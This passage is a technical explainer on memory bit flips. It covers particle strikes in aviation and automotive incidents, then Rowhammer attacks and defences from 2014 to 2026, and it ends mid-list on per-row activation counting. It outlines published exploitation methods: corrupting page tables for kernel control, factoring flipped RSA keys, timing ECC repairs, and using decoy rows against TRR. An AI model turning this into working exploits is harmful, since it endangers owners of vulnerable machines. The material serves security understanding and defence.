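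The software did not count the votes twice or cross-check the totals, so the error was noticed only because the result was impossible. If the list had received 300 votes and the candidate 100, a flip in the fourth bit would have given the candidate 108, and nobody would have questioned it. EDRi's *Irish Labour Party wants to stop e-voting* cites the incident alongside a proposal for a parallel paper record of every vote. The magnetic cards served the same purpose in Schaerbeek.

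### The false readings on Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth twice pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots. The first movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seatbelt against the ceiling. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

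The aircraft had three data units that measured quantities such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. One unit began sending brief wrong values, called spikes, and marked many of them as valid. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pushing the nose down.

To guard against bad readings, these computers compared all three angle-of-attack values and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those two differed greatly from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This method handled almost every kind of spike, but it could fail if a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first. The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million A330 and A340 flight hours in which this flaw had caused a dive.

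In 88% of the wrong values for Mach number, which is speed relative to the speed of sound, the binary digits exactly matched the aircraft's altitude at that moment. The first spike in the angle of attack, 50.625°, was probably an altitude value that the unit had labeled as an angle of attack. The unit sent each measurement as a 32-bit word, in which eight bits labeled the quantity and up to 19 held its value. At 37,000 feet, the two largest bits of the altitude are worth 32,768 and 4,096 feet. In a word for the angle of attack, the same two positions are worth 45° and 5.625°, which add up to 50.625°. The flight recorder did not store the smaller bits of the angle.

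Separate bit flips in the labels could not explain this. The label for angle of attack differs from every altitude label in at least two bits. Random flips would also have produced many labels that the unit never used, leaving gaps in the data that investigators did not see. The ATSB concluded that a single event had disturbed the unit's processor, which then kept producing errors until the unit was switched off. The table shows how the bureau assessed the possible triggers.

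| Possible trigger | Main evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Software bug | One unit failed this way twice, while thousands of similar units never did | Very unlikely |
| Corrupted software | Checks after the flights found the software intact | Very unlikely |
| Hardware fault | Inspections and tests found none | Very unlikely |
| Heat, vibration or other physical conditions | Tests beyond the usual standards caused no failure | Very unlikely |
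| Electrical interference from the aircraft | Tests caused no failure, but could not recreate the exact conditions | Unlikely |
| Interference from outside, such as a nearby naval transmitter | The unit's model had passed tests at 25,000 times the current the transmitter would have induced | Very unlikely |
| Particle strike | Nobody tested the affected units, and limited tests on others produced no spikes | Insufficient evidence to estimate |

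Later accounts have misreported the last row. *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, says the investigators considered a particle strike extremely unlikely, but the investigators did not estimate its likelihood.

In 2005, while investigating a different fault, the manufacturer had tested the effects of particle strikes on this model by exposing units to a beam of billions of neutrons per square centimetre each second. In the only run with the same type of processor module, the software became corrupted after about a minute, but no spikes appeared. This is only weak evidence against a particle strike as the cause, because a rare failure might need many more runs or neutrons of higher energy. An expert advised the ATSB to test the affected units in a beam with a wide range of energies. The manufacturers did not think this test worthwhile, partly because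 a more common failure might shut the unit down before the rare one appeared.

A particle strike is a possible cause, given how often strikes and failures normally happen. The manufacturer calculated that particles would flip a bit in this unit's memory about once in 51,000 hours if the memory had no error correction. At that rate, units of this model would have had about 2,500 flips in their 128 million hours of operation. Only three known failures involved spikes, so even if a flip caused each one, more than 99.8% of flips had no such effect.

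But two of the three failures occurred in the same unit. If three failures were spread at random over 8,000 units, the chance that any unit would have more than one would be about 0.04%. The ATSB therefore thought the affected units probably had a hardware weakness that made them more susceptible to some rare trigger. Airbus could prevent another accident of this kind by redesigning the algorithm that had let the spikes through, even without identifying the trigger.

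### Toyota's throttle and two views of the same car

From 2000 to 2010, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) received 9,698 reports of unintended acceleration, 3,054 of them about Toyotas. The number of reports rose after publicity about the problem, so it was a poor measure of how often the problem occurred. The agency asked NASA whether Toyota's electronic throttle could be the cause. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) focused on the 2005 Camry.

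NASA considered six outside theories, including particle strikes. Its response to the particle-strike theory relied on the car's design, which it said included memory with error correction, software copies of critical values and two processors that checked each other. Engineers also searched more than 280,000 lines of code and exposed six complainants' cars to strong electrical interference. They found no electronic fault likely to have caused the large throttle openings.

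NASA cautioned that the lack of proof did not rule out the electronics as a cause of the events. The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, left out this caution. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes him as saying there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Period." Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a critic of both agencies, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to find out how the agencies had reached their conclusions.

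In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury decided Bookout v. Toyota, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in a 2005 Camry. Michael Barr, a software expert who had examined Toyota's source code, testified for the plaintiffs. He said that the main processor's memory had no error correction, although NASA had believed it did, and that the software did not keep copies of some critical values. According to Barr, one flipped bit could stop the task that controlled the throttle, along with several of the car's safeguards. Testers had confirmed this in a Camry by deliberately changing the bit. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in damages.

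If Barr was right about the memory, part of NASA's case against a particle strike fails. But the Camry tests showed only what a flipped bit could do, and nobody showed that a bit had flipped before the crash. Barr also argued that software bugs could corrupt the same memory. His main criticism was that one wrong bit could disable both the throttle control and its safeguards, which applies whether a particle or a bug changed the bit.

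### JetBlue Flight 1230 and the A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries. According to preliminary information from the US authorities, published by the French investigation agency BEA in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably happened during a switchover between elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which control surfaces on the tail and wings.

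Four weeks later, Airbus announced that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data that the flight controls need. The warning concerned one type of ELAC running software version L104. Airbus told operators to go back to the previous version, L103+, and European and US regulators made the change compulsory the same day (Daniels, 2026, *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*). The order affected about 6,000 aircraft. Most needed only a quick software update, but about 1,000 older ones needed more work (Kammel and Philip, 2025, *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident*). By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

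Scientists who study space weather doubted that the sun was to blame. Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?* quotes Clive Dyer of the University of Surrey, who called solar radiation that day unremarkable and far below the level that would affect aircraft electronics. Dyer suggested that a cosmic ray from outside the solar system had hit the computer. SIDC also found no burst of solar protons under way and considered a cosmic ray the most plausible cause. A powerful solar storm began on 11 November, 12 days after the flight.

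Cosmic rays flip bits at cruising altitude even when the sun is quiet. During the November storm, radiation at that altitude reached nearly ten times its normal level, and British experts estimated that aircraft memory could have about 60 errors per gigabyte each hour. If errors rise in proportion to radiation, the normal rate would be around six. At that rate, if each of 6,000 aircraft had one megabyte of such memory in its flight computers and flew eight hours a day, the fleet would have nearly 300 flips a day. Because flips would be so common, blaming one for the aircraft's movement also requires explaining why it would have had that effect.

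According to SIDC, Airbus reached its conclusion by trying many scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruling out all of them except a bit flip caused by radiation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) was more cautious in its preliminary report, released on 29 January 2026 (AeroInside, *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*). The text on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database, lists the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation. In May 2026, Daniels wrote that the investigation was still open and that Airbus had released no further information.

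Passengers who sued JetBlue and Airbus offer another explanation. Their complaint alleges that JetBlue knew of a recurring fault across the fleet in which an ELAC switchover suddenly changed the aircraft's pitch (AirlineGeeks, *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*). They point out that the French notice mentions a switchover and not radiation. However, the notice describes when the aircraft pitched down, not what triggered it. A flipped bit could have caused the switchover, or a software fault could have caused the pitch-down without any flip.

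The trigger is uncertain, but the remedy suggests that the software mattered. Reverting from L104 to L103+ does not reduce the number of particles that hit the computer, so it can help against radiation only if the older version handles wrong values better. Daniels guesses that L104 introduced a function that the other computers did not cross-check, and that it did not keep three copies of critical data. In the mailing-list discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, an engineer noted that a new conditional statement could in theory make software more vulnerable. For example, if a program starts using a stored bit to choose between two commands, a flip that was once harmless can select the wrong command.

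### Distinguishing a particle strike from an unknown cause

Ruling out other causes makes a particle strike more likely, but it also makes causes that nobody has thought of more likely by the same factor. This weakness affects all the aircraft cases and Schaerbeek. Suppose investigators begin by giving a particle strike a 10% chance, the other causes on their list 80%, and causes that nobody has thought of 10%. Tests then reduce the other listed causes from 80 points to 4. The remaining points add up to 24, so a particle strike now has a probability of 10/24, or 42%. Causes that nobody has thought of also have a probability of 42%, so investigators who blame a cosmic ray at this stage may simply not know the cause.

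To attribute a failure to a particle strike with more confidence, investigators need evidence that other causes would not produce. The ATSB thought the most useful method was to compare the failure rate with the number of neutrons. Neutrons are more common at altitude, and about four times as common near the poles as where the Qantas accident happened, so faults caused by neutrons should also be more common in those places. The ATSB could not check this because there had been only three failures.

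Software can also record its own errors. In the early 2000s, Daniels helped write landing-gear software for the Airbus A380 that kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits inverted. When one copy became corrupted, the software restored it from the others and added the error to a count in permanent memory. Such a count would show how often values change in flight, but not whether particles caused the changes. Investigators of the earlier accidents had much less data. The faulty Qantas unit failed to store some of its fault messages, and NASA found that Toyota's cars could not record what the software was doing before an unintended acceleration.

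## How Rowhammer corrupts memory by reading it, 2014 to 2018

Rowhammer, like a particle strike, flips bits in DRAM. Investigators can rarely reproduce a suspected particle strike, but a program can cause Rowhammer on demand by reading memory. The effect depends on how a DRAM chip reads its cells.

### Rows, activation and refresh

A DRAM chip contains a grid of cells, each a capacitor behind a transistor switch. The transistors in a row share a control wire called the wordline, and the cells in a column share a wire called the bitline. To read any cell, the chip must activate the whole row by raising the voltage on the wordline, which connects every capacitor in the row to its bitline. The charge flows out into a set of amplifiers called the row buffer, which immediately writes the values back at full strength. The processor can then read or write any part of the row through the buffer.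 Rows that share a buffer form a bank, and the chip must close one row in a bank before it opens another.

Refreshing a row is electrically the same as activating it, because the buffer reads each cell and restores its charge. The DDR3 standard, which was current in 2014, requires this at least once every 64 milliseconds. Opening and closing a row takes about 50 nanoseconds. At one activation every 55 nanoseconds, a program can therefore activate the same row over a million times between refreshes:

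64 milliseconds ÷ 55 nanoseconds ≈ 1.16 million

Each activation slightly disturbs the cells in nearby rows. This is usually harmless, because a refresh restores their charge before the effect adds up. But if a program activates a row often enough between refreshes, a cell next to it can lose so much charge that the buffer misreads it at the next refresh. The problem grew as manufacturers shrank their chips, since smaller cells hold less charge and sit closer together.

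### The 2014 tests

In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), Kim, Daly and colleagues tested 129 DDR3 modules from three manufacturers. They activated each row as fast as the chips allowed and checked for changed bits. Bits flipped in 110 modules (85%), including every module made in 2012 or 2013. As few as 139,000 activations caused a flip, about an eighth of the number that fit between two refreshes. In the worst module, one cell in 1,700 was vulnerable.

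The team also flipped bits on ordinary computers with a program that needed no special privileges. It read alternately from two rows in the same bank, which forced the chip to keep closing one and opening the other. On one Intel machine it flipped over 22,000 bits in two tests. A control program that read a single address repeatedly flipped none, because the chip opened the row once and served every read from the buffer. The flips therefore came from opening and closing rows rather than from the reads themselves. By 2018, researchers had found machines on which reading one address was enough to flip bits, probably because those machines' memory controllers closed rows early.

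Rowhammer mostly affected cells other than the leakiest ones. In each of three modules, Kim and colleagues identified about a million of the leakiest cells, and at most 700 of them were vulnerable to Rowhammer. A factory test for leaky cells would therefore miss nearly all of the vulnerable ones. Heat, which flipped the bits in the attack on Java, had little effect on Rowhammer. In a ten-round test, 73% to 78% of the vulnerable cells flipped in every round.

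Kim and colleagues described the problem as a failure of memory isolation. Software relies on reads changing no data and on writes changing only the data at the address written. Rowhammer breaks both rules. An operating system divides memory into blocks called pages, and the processor stops each program from accessing pages that belong to others. Different rows generally hold different pages, so a program that reads only its own page can change data in another program's page.

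### What device physics explains

In 2014, Kim and colleagues could only suggest causes, because they had not examined the chips' individual transistors. Later research identified two main mechanisms. One is electrical coupling, in which a voltage change on one wordline briefly raises the voltage on the next and makes its transistors leak. The other involves charge traps, defects in the transistor that capture electrons and release them later.

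*Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) explains that the traps' effect depends on the cell layout. In modern chips, two cells in adjacent rows share a strip of silicon. For half the cells in a row, the hammered wordline next to them controls the other cell on their strip. Traps near this wordline capture electrons while it is on and release them when it turns off. Some drift into the victim cell's capacitor and lower its voltage, so a charged cell gradually drains. For the other half, the hammered wordline only passes by the strip. While it is on, its electric field pulls electrons out of the victim cell, and not all of them return afterwards, so the cell's voltage rises and an empty cell gradually charges. In the modules that Kim and colleagues checked for the direction of flips, nearly all flips came from cells losing charge, but newer chips show both kinds.

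Earlier device models did not correctly predict which way cells flip. In the leading model, hammering the rows on both sides of a victim row should drain charged cells and suppress the opposite error, in which empty cells gain charge. In real chips, both errors occur, and empty cells start to flip after fewer activations than charged ones. In the updated model, a trap near one wordline drains the cell and a trap near the other charges it. If this is right, few cells should flip in both directions, and in the modules tested, only about 1.5% to 6.8% of the affected positions did.

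Other parts of the explanation are still inferred. With enough hammering, more charged cells flip than empty ones. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* suggests that manufacturing leaves more traps on the side that drains cells, but nobody has reported a direct comparison of the two sides.

In *A Principled Architecture-Level Error Model*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) used the updated physics to predict how many activations cause the first bit flip. They fitted their model to 72 measurements from each memory device and compared it with 178 new ones, some with access patterns and timings not used in the fitting. Across 24 DDR4 modules and one stack of high-bandwidth memory, 94.4% of the predictions were within 15% of the measured value. Because the model needs measurements from each device, it cannot predict how vulnerable a chip will be from its design alone.

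### A defence based on chance

Refreshing memory more often can prevent Rowhammer errors, but the worst module in the 2014 study needed a refresh every 8.2 milliseconds. Kim and colleagues calculated that refreshing that often would take up 11% to 35% of a module's time. Counting every row's activations would avoid unnecessary refreshes, but a system with millions of rows would need millions of counters.

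They proposed a method that needs no counters, called PARA (probabilistic adjacent row activation). Whenever the memory controller closes a row, it refreshes one of the two adjacent rows with a small probability p, choosing between them at random. A particular neighbour therefore gets a refresh with probability p/2 each time. If a cell flips after N activations without a refresh, the chance that an attacker gets through a run of N is

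(1 − p/2)^N

The table gives this chance for p = 0.001.

| Activations needed for a flip (N) | Chance that a run of N succeeds |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.9 × 10^−22 |
| 50,000 | 1.4 × 10^−11 |
| 25,000 | 3.7 × 10^−6 |
| 5,000 | 0.08 |

If flipping a bit takes 100,000 activations, Kim and colleagues put the chance of an error with this defence at about 1 in 11 trillion a year, assuming one such run in every refresh interval. If it takes only 5,000, a single run succeeds 8% of the time. An attacker who kept hammering would then succeed after about 22,000 activations on average, which take little more than a millisecond.

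The protection collapses because N is in the exponent. When N falls to a twentieth, the expected number of refreshes during a run falls from 50 to 2.5, and a run with no refresh is no longer unusual. To restore the original protection, the controller would have to raise p to about 0.02, issuing twenty times as many extra refreshes. In simulations with p = 0.005, PARA slowed programs by only 0.2% on average, but a lower N requires a higher p, which slows them more.

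Choosing p also requires knowing N, which DRAM manufacturers do not publish. Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)*, searched 212 DDR4 chips for the first bit flip at 1,000 to 25,000 activations of each row beside the victim. They found that a row's threshold changes unpredictably over time, so a single measurement may be too high. Using PARA also requires knowing which rows are physically adjacent, but manufacturers can number rows out of physical order and replace faulty rows with spares elsewhere on the chip.

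### From a flipped bit to control of the kernel

Kim and colleagues suspected that an attacker could use the flips to take over a computer, but did not try it themselves. Seaborn and Dullien (2015), of Google's security research team Project Zero, found two ways to do it. Of the 29 laptops they tested, 15 had flips, although the sample was too small to represent laptops in general.

Their main attack gave an ordinary Linux program the powers of the kernel, the core of the operating system, with access to all of memory. The kernel keeps page tables, which record where each program's pages are in physical memory. The processor uses these tables on every memory access, and only the kernel may change them. A program that could edit its own page table could give itself access to any page in the machine.

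Suppose an entry in a program's page table points to physical page 1,000, which holds the program's own data. If the bit worth 16 flips, the entry points to page 1,016. If that page contains one of the program's page tables, the program can now write to the table as if it were ordinary data. It can then change the table to reach the rest of memory, because the processor enforces the permissions the tables specify even when the tables are wrong.

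A random flip would rarely have this result. Seaborn and Dullien improved the odds by filling most of memory with page tables, so that a wrong page number would probably lead to one. The attack on Java had filled memory with pointers for the same reason. Because Rowhammer flips tend to recur in the same cells, their attack could also look for flips in its own memory first and ignore the useless ones, such as a flip that produces a page number larger than the machine's memory. With the lamp, Govindavajhala and Appel had to wait for a useful flip and risk crashing the machine in the meantime.

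Their other attack escaped from Native Client, a system that let the Chrome browser run untrusted machine code. Native Client checked the code before running it and allowed only safe instructions, but a bit flip after the check could turn a safe instruction into an unsafe one. The program could read its own code, so it could wait for a useful flip. Seaborn and Dullien could exploit 13% of the possible flips in the instructions they targeted.

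### Web pages, phones and virtual machines

The first attacks needed a special instruction to remove data from the processor's cache. Without it, repeated reads would come from the cache and not open the DRAM row. Google therefore banned the instruction from Native Client. *Rowhammer.js* (Gruss, Maurice and Mangard, 2015) showed that ordinary reads were enough, because reading other suitable addresses pushes the data out of the cache. The paper evaluated over 18,000 patterns of reads to find ones that did this fast enough, and its method made the Native Client attack possible again.

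It also allowed Gruss and colleagues to flip bits from JavaScript, the language of web pages, which gives programs no direct access to memory addresses. Their proof of concept for taking over a computer worked in Firefox on Linux but not in Chrome. They considered it less realistic as an attack on real users because finding a useful flip could take several hours and the victim had to keep the page open.

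*Drammer* (van der Veen, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2016) showed that phones could read memory fast enough for Rowhammer, which researchers had doubted. It reported bit flips in 17 of 21 phones and other devices with 32-bit processors, and in one of six with 64-bit processors. The team's Android app took full control of a phone without asking for permissions or using a software bug. It also left less to chance than the Linux attack because Android reuses freed memory predictably, so the app could get the kernel to place a page table exactly where a known vulnerable cell was.

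Cloud customers often share a physical machine, each running a virtual machine that should be isolated from the rest. In *Flip Feng Shui*, Razavi, Gras and colleagues (2016) attacked one virtual machine from another by using memory deduplication, which saves space by keeping a single read-only copy of identical pages. An attacker who can guess the contents of a victim's page can create an identical one on top of a vulnerable cell. If the system keeps the attacker's copy, the victim's data now sits on that cell. The read-only mark does not protect the data, because Rowhammer changes the page without writing to it.

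The team used this to change one bit of a public key that controlled who could log in to the victim's machine. The RSA key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and it is secure because nobody can find those primes in a reasonable time. Changing one bit usually gives a number with more and smaller factors. For example, 3,233 is 53 × 61, but flipping the bit worth 4 gives 3,237, which is 3 × 13 × 83. For keys of 1,024 to 2,048 bits, Razavi and colleagues estimated that 12% to 22% of arbitrary flips give a number that an attacker can factor efficiently. With a few dozen flips to choose from, they could always find one that worked. The attacker can then calculate a private key that matches the damaged public key and log in. *One Bit Flips, One Cloud Flops*, by Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, also studied attacks between virtual machines. Later researchers used Rowhammer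 against graphics processors and neural networks.

### A fault rate that the attacker chooses

The industry had known about Rowhammer since at least 2012, when Intel applied for patents on ways to prevent it. Seaborn and Dullien suspected that manufacturers had considered it only a reliability problem. In *RowHammer*, Mutlu and Kim describe it as perhaps the first circuit failure to become a practical and widespread security vulnerability.

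Beigi and colleagues measured two rates of ordinary faults in DRAM. At the lower rate, a chip would develop a new fault about once in 1,600 years. Van der Veen and colleagues caused up to 150 bit flips a minute on one phone, in a test where they had full control of the device. The ordinary fault rate doesn't predict how often bits will flip on a machine running a hostile program, because the program controls which rows it hammers and how often.

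Making flips less frequent may only slow an attacker down. Seaborn and Dullien could flip a bit on one laptop in under five minutes. After they installed a firmware update that they thought had increased the refresh rate, a flip took almost 40 minutes.

Error-correcting memory has a similar weakness. The usual code may miss three or more flips in the same 64-bit word. In one two-gigabyte module, Kim and colleagues found about 10 million vulnerable cells, and 2,266 words contained at least three of them. Chance alone would produce about as many, since scattering 10 million cells at random over the module's 268 million words would put three or more in about 2,300 words.

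## Defences against Rowhammer and how they failed, 2018 to 2026

Every defence against Rowhammer depends on a simplified account of which memory cells hammering disturbs, how many activations this takes and how many bits flip at once. From 2019 onwards, researchers broke one defence after another by finding something these accounts had left out. In Intel's review *Rowhammer: Whose Issue to Mitigate?*, Cojocar and Leong (2026) conclude that security assumptions have "a finite lifespan".

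### Finding three weak bits separately

Three bit flips in one word can defeat the usual error-correcting code, but an attacker who doesn't know which cells are weak will probably cause a detectable two-bit error first, which may crash the machine. ECCploit, a 2019 attack on DDR3 memory, avoids this problem by locating each weak cell separately.

The attack works because reading a word takes measurably longer when the hardware has to correct it, so an attacker can detect a single flip even though the memory returns the right data. The attacker can also choose which cells can flip, because a cell that flips by losing charge cannot flip when it is empty. Suppose cells 5, 20 and 41 of a word are weak. The attacker finds each one while the other two are empty, then arranges for all three to be charged and hammers again. The decoder may then treat the three flips as a single flip.

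*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later DDR4 attack, ECC.fail, used the same kind of delay. The designers of the error-correcting code had planned for random faults, so they had no reason to hide how long a repair takes.

Cojocar and Leong still recommend error correction, because it makes attacks harder. Intel has a version of it that transforms the data with a secret key before storing them, so the decoder's response to a given set of flips is hard to predict. A flip in encrypted data still changes the decrypted data, and Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* concludes that encryption is of no real value against Rowhammer unless the system also checks cryptographically that the data are unchanged.

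### Hiding the hammered row among decoys

Manufacturers built a different defence, target row refresh (TRR), into DDR4 chips. The chip tracks a small number of frequently activated rows and refreshes the neighbours of any that seem likely to cause bit flips. These extra refreshes happen during ordinary refresh commands, so software does not need to change. The design relies on the attacker hammering only a few rows at a time.

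TRRespass, published in 2020, broke this assumption by hammering many rows at once. The aggressors are the hammered rows next to the victim row, and the rest are decoys that fill up the chip's tracker so that it fails to track the aggressors. For example, a later attack on a graphics card whose tracker had 16 entries used one aggressor and 23 decoys.

This wastes most of the attacker's activations, because only one in 24 disturbs the victim. Blacksmith, an attack from 2021, activates the aggressors more often than the decoys. It can do so because TRR acts at predictable times, at multiples of the interval between refresh commands. The attacker activates decoys at those times and hammers the aggressors in between. Blacksmith flipped up to 550,000 bits per gigabyte of DDR4, or about one bit in 16,000.

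PARA, the random defence that Kim and colleagues proposed in 2014, gives every activation the same chance of triggering a refresh, so an attacker has no schedule to learn. Google criticizes TRR for having too little randomness, which lets anyone who works out how it operates design a pattern that avoids it.

Intel put a similar defence in the memory controller, the part of the processor that sends commands to the DRAM. Like PARA, it needs correct information about which rows are physically adjacent; otherwise it may refresh the wrong ones. Cojocar and Leong write that Intel has had to study real DRAM chips and work with the manufacturers to improve this information.

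### Disturbance at a distance, and over time

TRR was also designed on the assumption that hammering endangers only the adjacent rows. Half-Double, an attack that Google researchers announced in 2021, flips bits two rows away. Suppose rows A, B and C are consecutive and the attacker hammers A. The chip refreshes B to protect it, but a refresh also activates the row, so TRR's own refreshes of B disturb C. Together with the weaker effect of hammering A, they can flip bits in C.

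Counting activations may not be enough for a defence, because of two other effects. *JENGA* (Abgrall, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) lists RowPress and ColumnDisturb as separate disturbance mechanisms that make the problem worse. In RowPress, reported in 2023, the attacker keeps a row open for longer each time, and the neighbouring cells flip after far fewer activations. This fits one of the mechanisms behind Rowhammer, which acts for as long as the wordline is on. A program can keep a row open by reading one part of it after another, and a counter would record a single activation however long the row stayed open.

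ColumnDisturb, reported in 2025, acts through the bitlines. Each bitline crosses many rows, so hammering one row can disturb cells far from it. Refreshing only the nearest rows doesn't protect those cells.

### Phoenix and the refreshes it has to follow

DDR5 memory at first seemed much harder to attack. SecurityWeek reported that ZenHammer, an attack on computers with AMD processors, caused bit flips on only one of ten DDR5 devices. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) found that improved TRR was responsible. They worked out its rules by experiment, using test boards that Google had developed with the engineering company Antmicro. These boards can send a DDR5 chip precise commands that an ordinary computer cannot.

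The new TRR still had blind spots, but they were far fewer and spread over many refresh intervals. To use them, an attack has to stay synchronised with thousands of refresh operations. Suppose a chip fails to detect hammering in only one interval out of every 100. If the attacking program misses a single refresh, it will hammer one interval too late in that round and every round after it. Phoenix detects when it has missed a refresh and shifts its pattern to compensate.

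The Phoenix attack flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 modules tested and took full control of a desktop computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds. All the modules came from SK Hynix, and Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* notes that the tests used only one AMD platform, so the result does not show how many DDR5 modules are vulnerable overall. The researchers chose a single manufacturer because working out how each one implements the TRR defence takes so much effort, and they warned against assuming that other manufacturers' modules are safe.

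Refreshing the memory three times as often stopped Phoenix, but SecurityWeek reports that it reduced performance by 8.4%. AMD instead chose Mixed Refresh Mode, which changes how the memory controller schedules refreshes. Antipov (2026) reports in *Безопасность за чужой счёт* ("Security at someone else's expense") that new firmware for some Ryzen motherboards makes this mode the default. The mode can slow memory down, but PC Games Hardware, which described the change, published no measurements, and the 8.4% figure applies only to the tripled refresh rate.

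The mode also uses two more timing settings. If a user has set these too tightly, programs may crash, or the computer may fail to set up its memory when it starts. Switching back to the old mode can solve these problems, but it removes the protection. Home users therefore accept the mode's drawbacks to guard against an attack that researchers have shown in tests but that, according to Antipov, nobody has confirmed in a real incident.

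### From graphics memory to the host computer

Rowhammer attacks took longer to succeed on graphics processors (GPUs). GPU memory responds more slowly than a CPU's and refreshes more often, and the way addresses map to rows is secret. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) overcame these obstacles on Nvidia's RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. They flipped up to eight bits across four banks and used the flips to damage AI models. Nvidia said in July 2025 that turning on error correction mitigated the problem (quoted in The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026).

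In spring 2026, three attacks called GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach changed the GPU's page tables instead. A GPU can read and write its host computer's main memory, so a program that controls these tables may be able to take over the whole machine. GDDRHammer and GeForge worked only if the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, was off, but GPUBreach worked even with it on. All three flipped few bits, and error correction stopped them.

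The low number of flips follows from simple arithmetic. GDDR6 memory receives a refresh command about every 1.9 microseconds and refreshes every row within 32 milliseconds, which allows about 16,800 commands:

32 milliseconds ÷ 1.9 microseconds ≈ 16,800

GPUHammer activated the aggressor row once per command, or about 16,800 times before the victim's next refresh. Lin and colleagues found that the weakest cells on four Nvidia cards flipped after 12,300 to 15,800 activations. The attack could therefore flip only the weakest cells and those nearly as weak.

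To hammer harder, GPUThor first had to stop the GPU from merging its reads. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, and when threads in the same warp read the same row, the hardware combines the reads into one activation. GPUThor discovered this by timing sets of nine reads, which took 484 nanoseconds when every read went to a different row but 469 when some repeated a row within a warp. Reads from different warps to different parts of the row remained separate.

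The team also found that TRR on these cards probably acts only once in every 72 refresh intervals. They tried attack patterns of different lengths, and most that reliably flipped a bit had a length that divides 72. The final pattern lasts six intervals, activating the aggressor 40 times during the first five and only decoys during the sixth. This adds up to about 110,000 activations of the aggressor between refreshes of the victim, 6.6 times as many as in GPUHammer. The table compares the results with error correction off.

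| Attack | Hardware | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| Blacksmith | DDR4 main memory | up to 550,000 |

### Why more flips defeat error correction

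The error correction on these cards protects each 16 bytes of data separately, and a single flip in a 16-byte word does no harm. If n flips fall at random among N words, the number of words with two flips is about

n² ÷ 2N

Error correction appeared to stop GPU attacks because those attacks flipped too few bits for two to be likely to land in the same word. On the A5000, GPUThor flipped 94,389 bits in a region of about 16.8 million words. Chance alone would put two flips in about 265 of those words, and the team found 306. GPUHammer flipped only 658 bits in the same kind of test, so the expected number of words with two flips was 0.013. GPUThor flipped about 140 times as many bits, which made the expected number of double flips about 20,000 times higher.

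Across all four cards, the team found 387 double flips and two triple flips with error correction off. They could turn it on only for the A6000, because they rented the other three from a cloud provider that did not allow it. In tests of four banks on the A6000 with error correction on, hammering caused 94 errors that the code detected but could not repair, about one an hour. Each one stopped every program on the GPU until a reset. Hammering also caused one triple flip that the code treated as a single flip, so it flipped a fourth bit and reported the error as corrected.

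Lin and colleagues could take control of the host computer with both kinds of error. After the triple flip, the attacking program kept running with a corrupted page table, and the attack worked even with the IOMMU on. After a double flip, the GPU detects the error but lets programs run for about another 10 milliseconds. The attack needs less than one millisecond to gain full privileges on the host, but it works only if the IOMMU is off. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in places the attack could use. Preparing the attack took four days, mostly spent finding the weak bits separately, as in ECCploit. The final stage took under two minutes.

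The cards also replace a row with a spare after an uncorrectable error, but each bank has only eight spares. On the A6000, hammering used up one bank's spares within 18 hours. The card then reported a fault that entitles its owner to a replacement, so a dishonest owner could use Rowhammer to get a new card.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that GPUThor took over the host on all four cards with error correction on, but the team demonstrated this only on the A6000. The team saw no bit flips on newer GDDR6 cards or on the cards it tested with other kinds of memory. Nvidia published a new notice on 21 August 2026. According to OSG (2026), a network that shares research computers, Nvidia now recommends combining error correction with the IOMMU and watching for unusual numbers of errors. Updating the driver does not fully solve the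 problem.

### Counting every activation

TRR failed against decoys because it tracked too few rows. Per-row activation counting (PRAC), a method in the DDR5 standard, gives every row its own counter. Woo and Saileshwar (2025), in *When Mitigations Backfire*, describe how it works:

1. The counter sits in extra cells in the row itself. Each time the chip closes the row after an activation, it adds one to the count.
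2. When the count reaches a set limit, the chip sends an alert to the memory controller.
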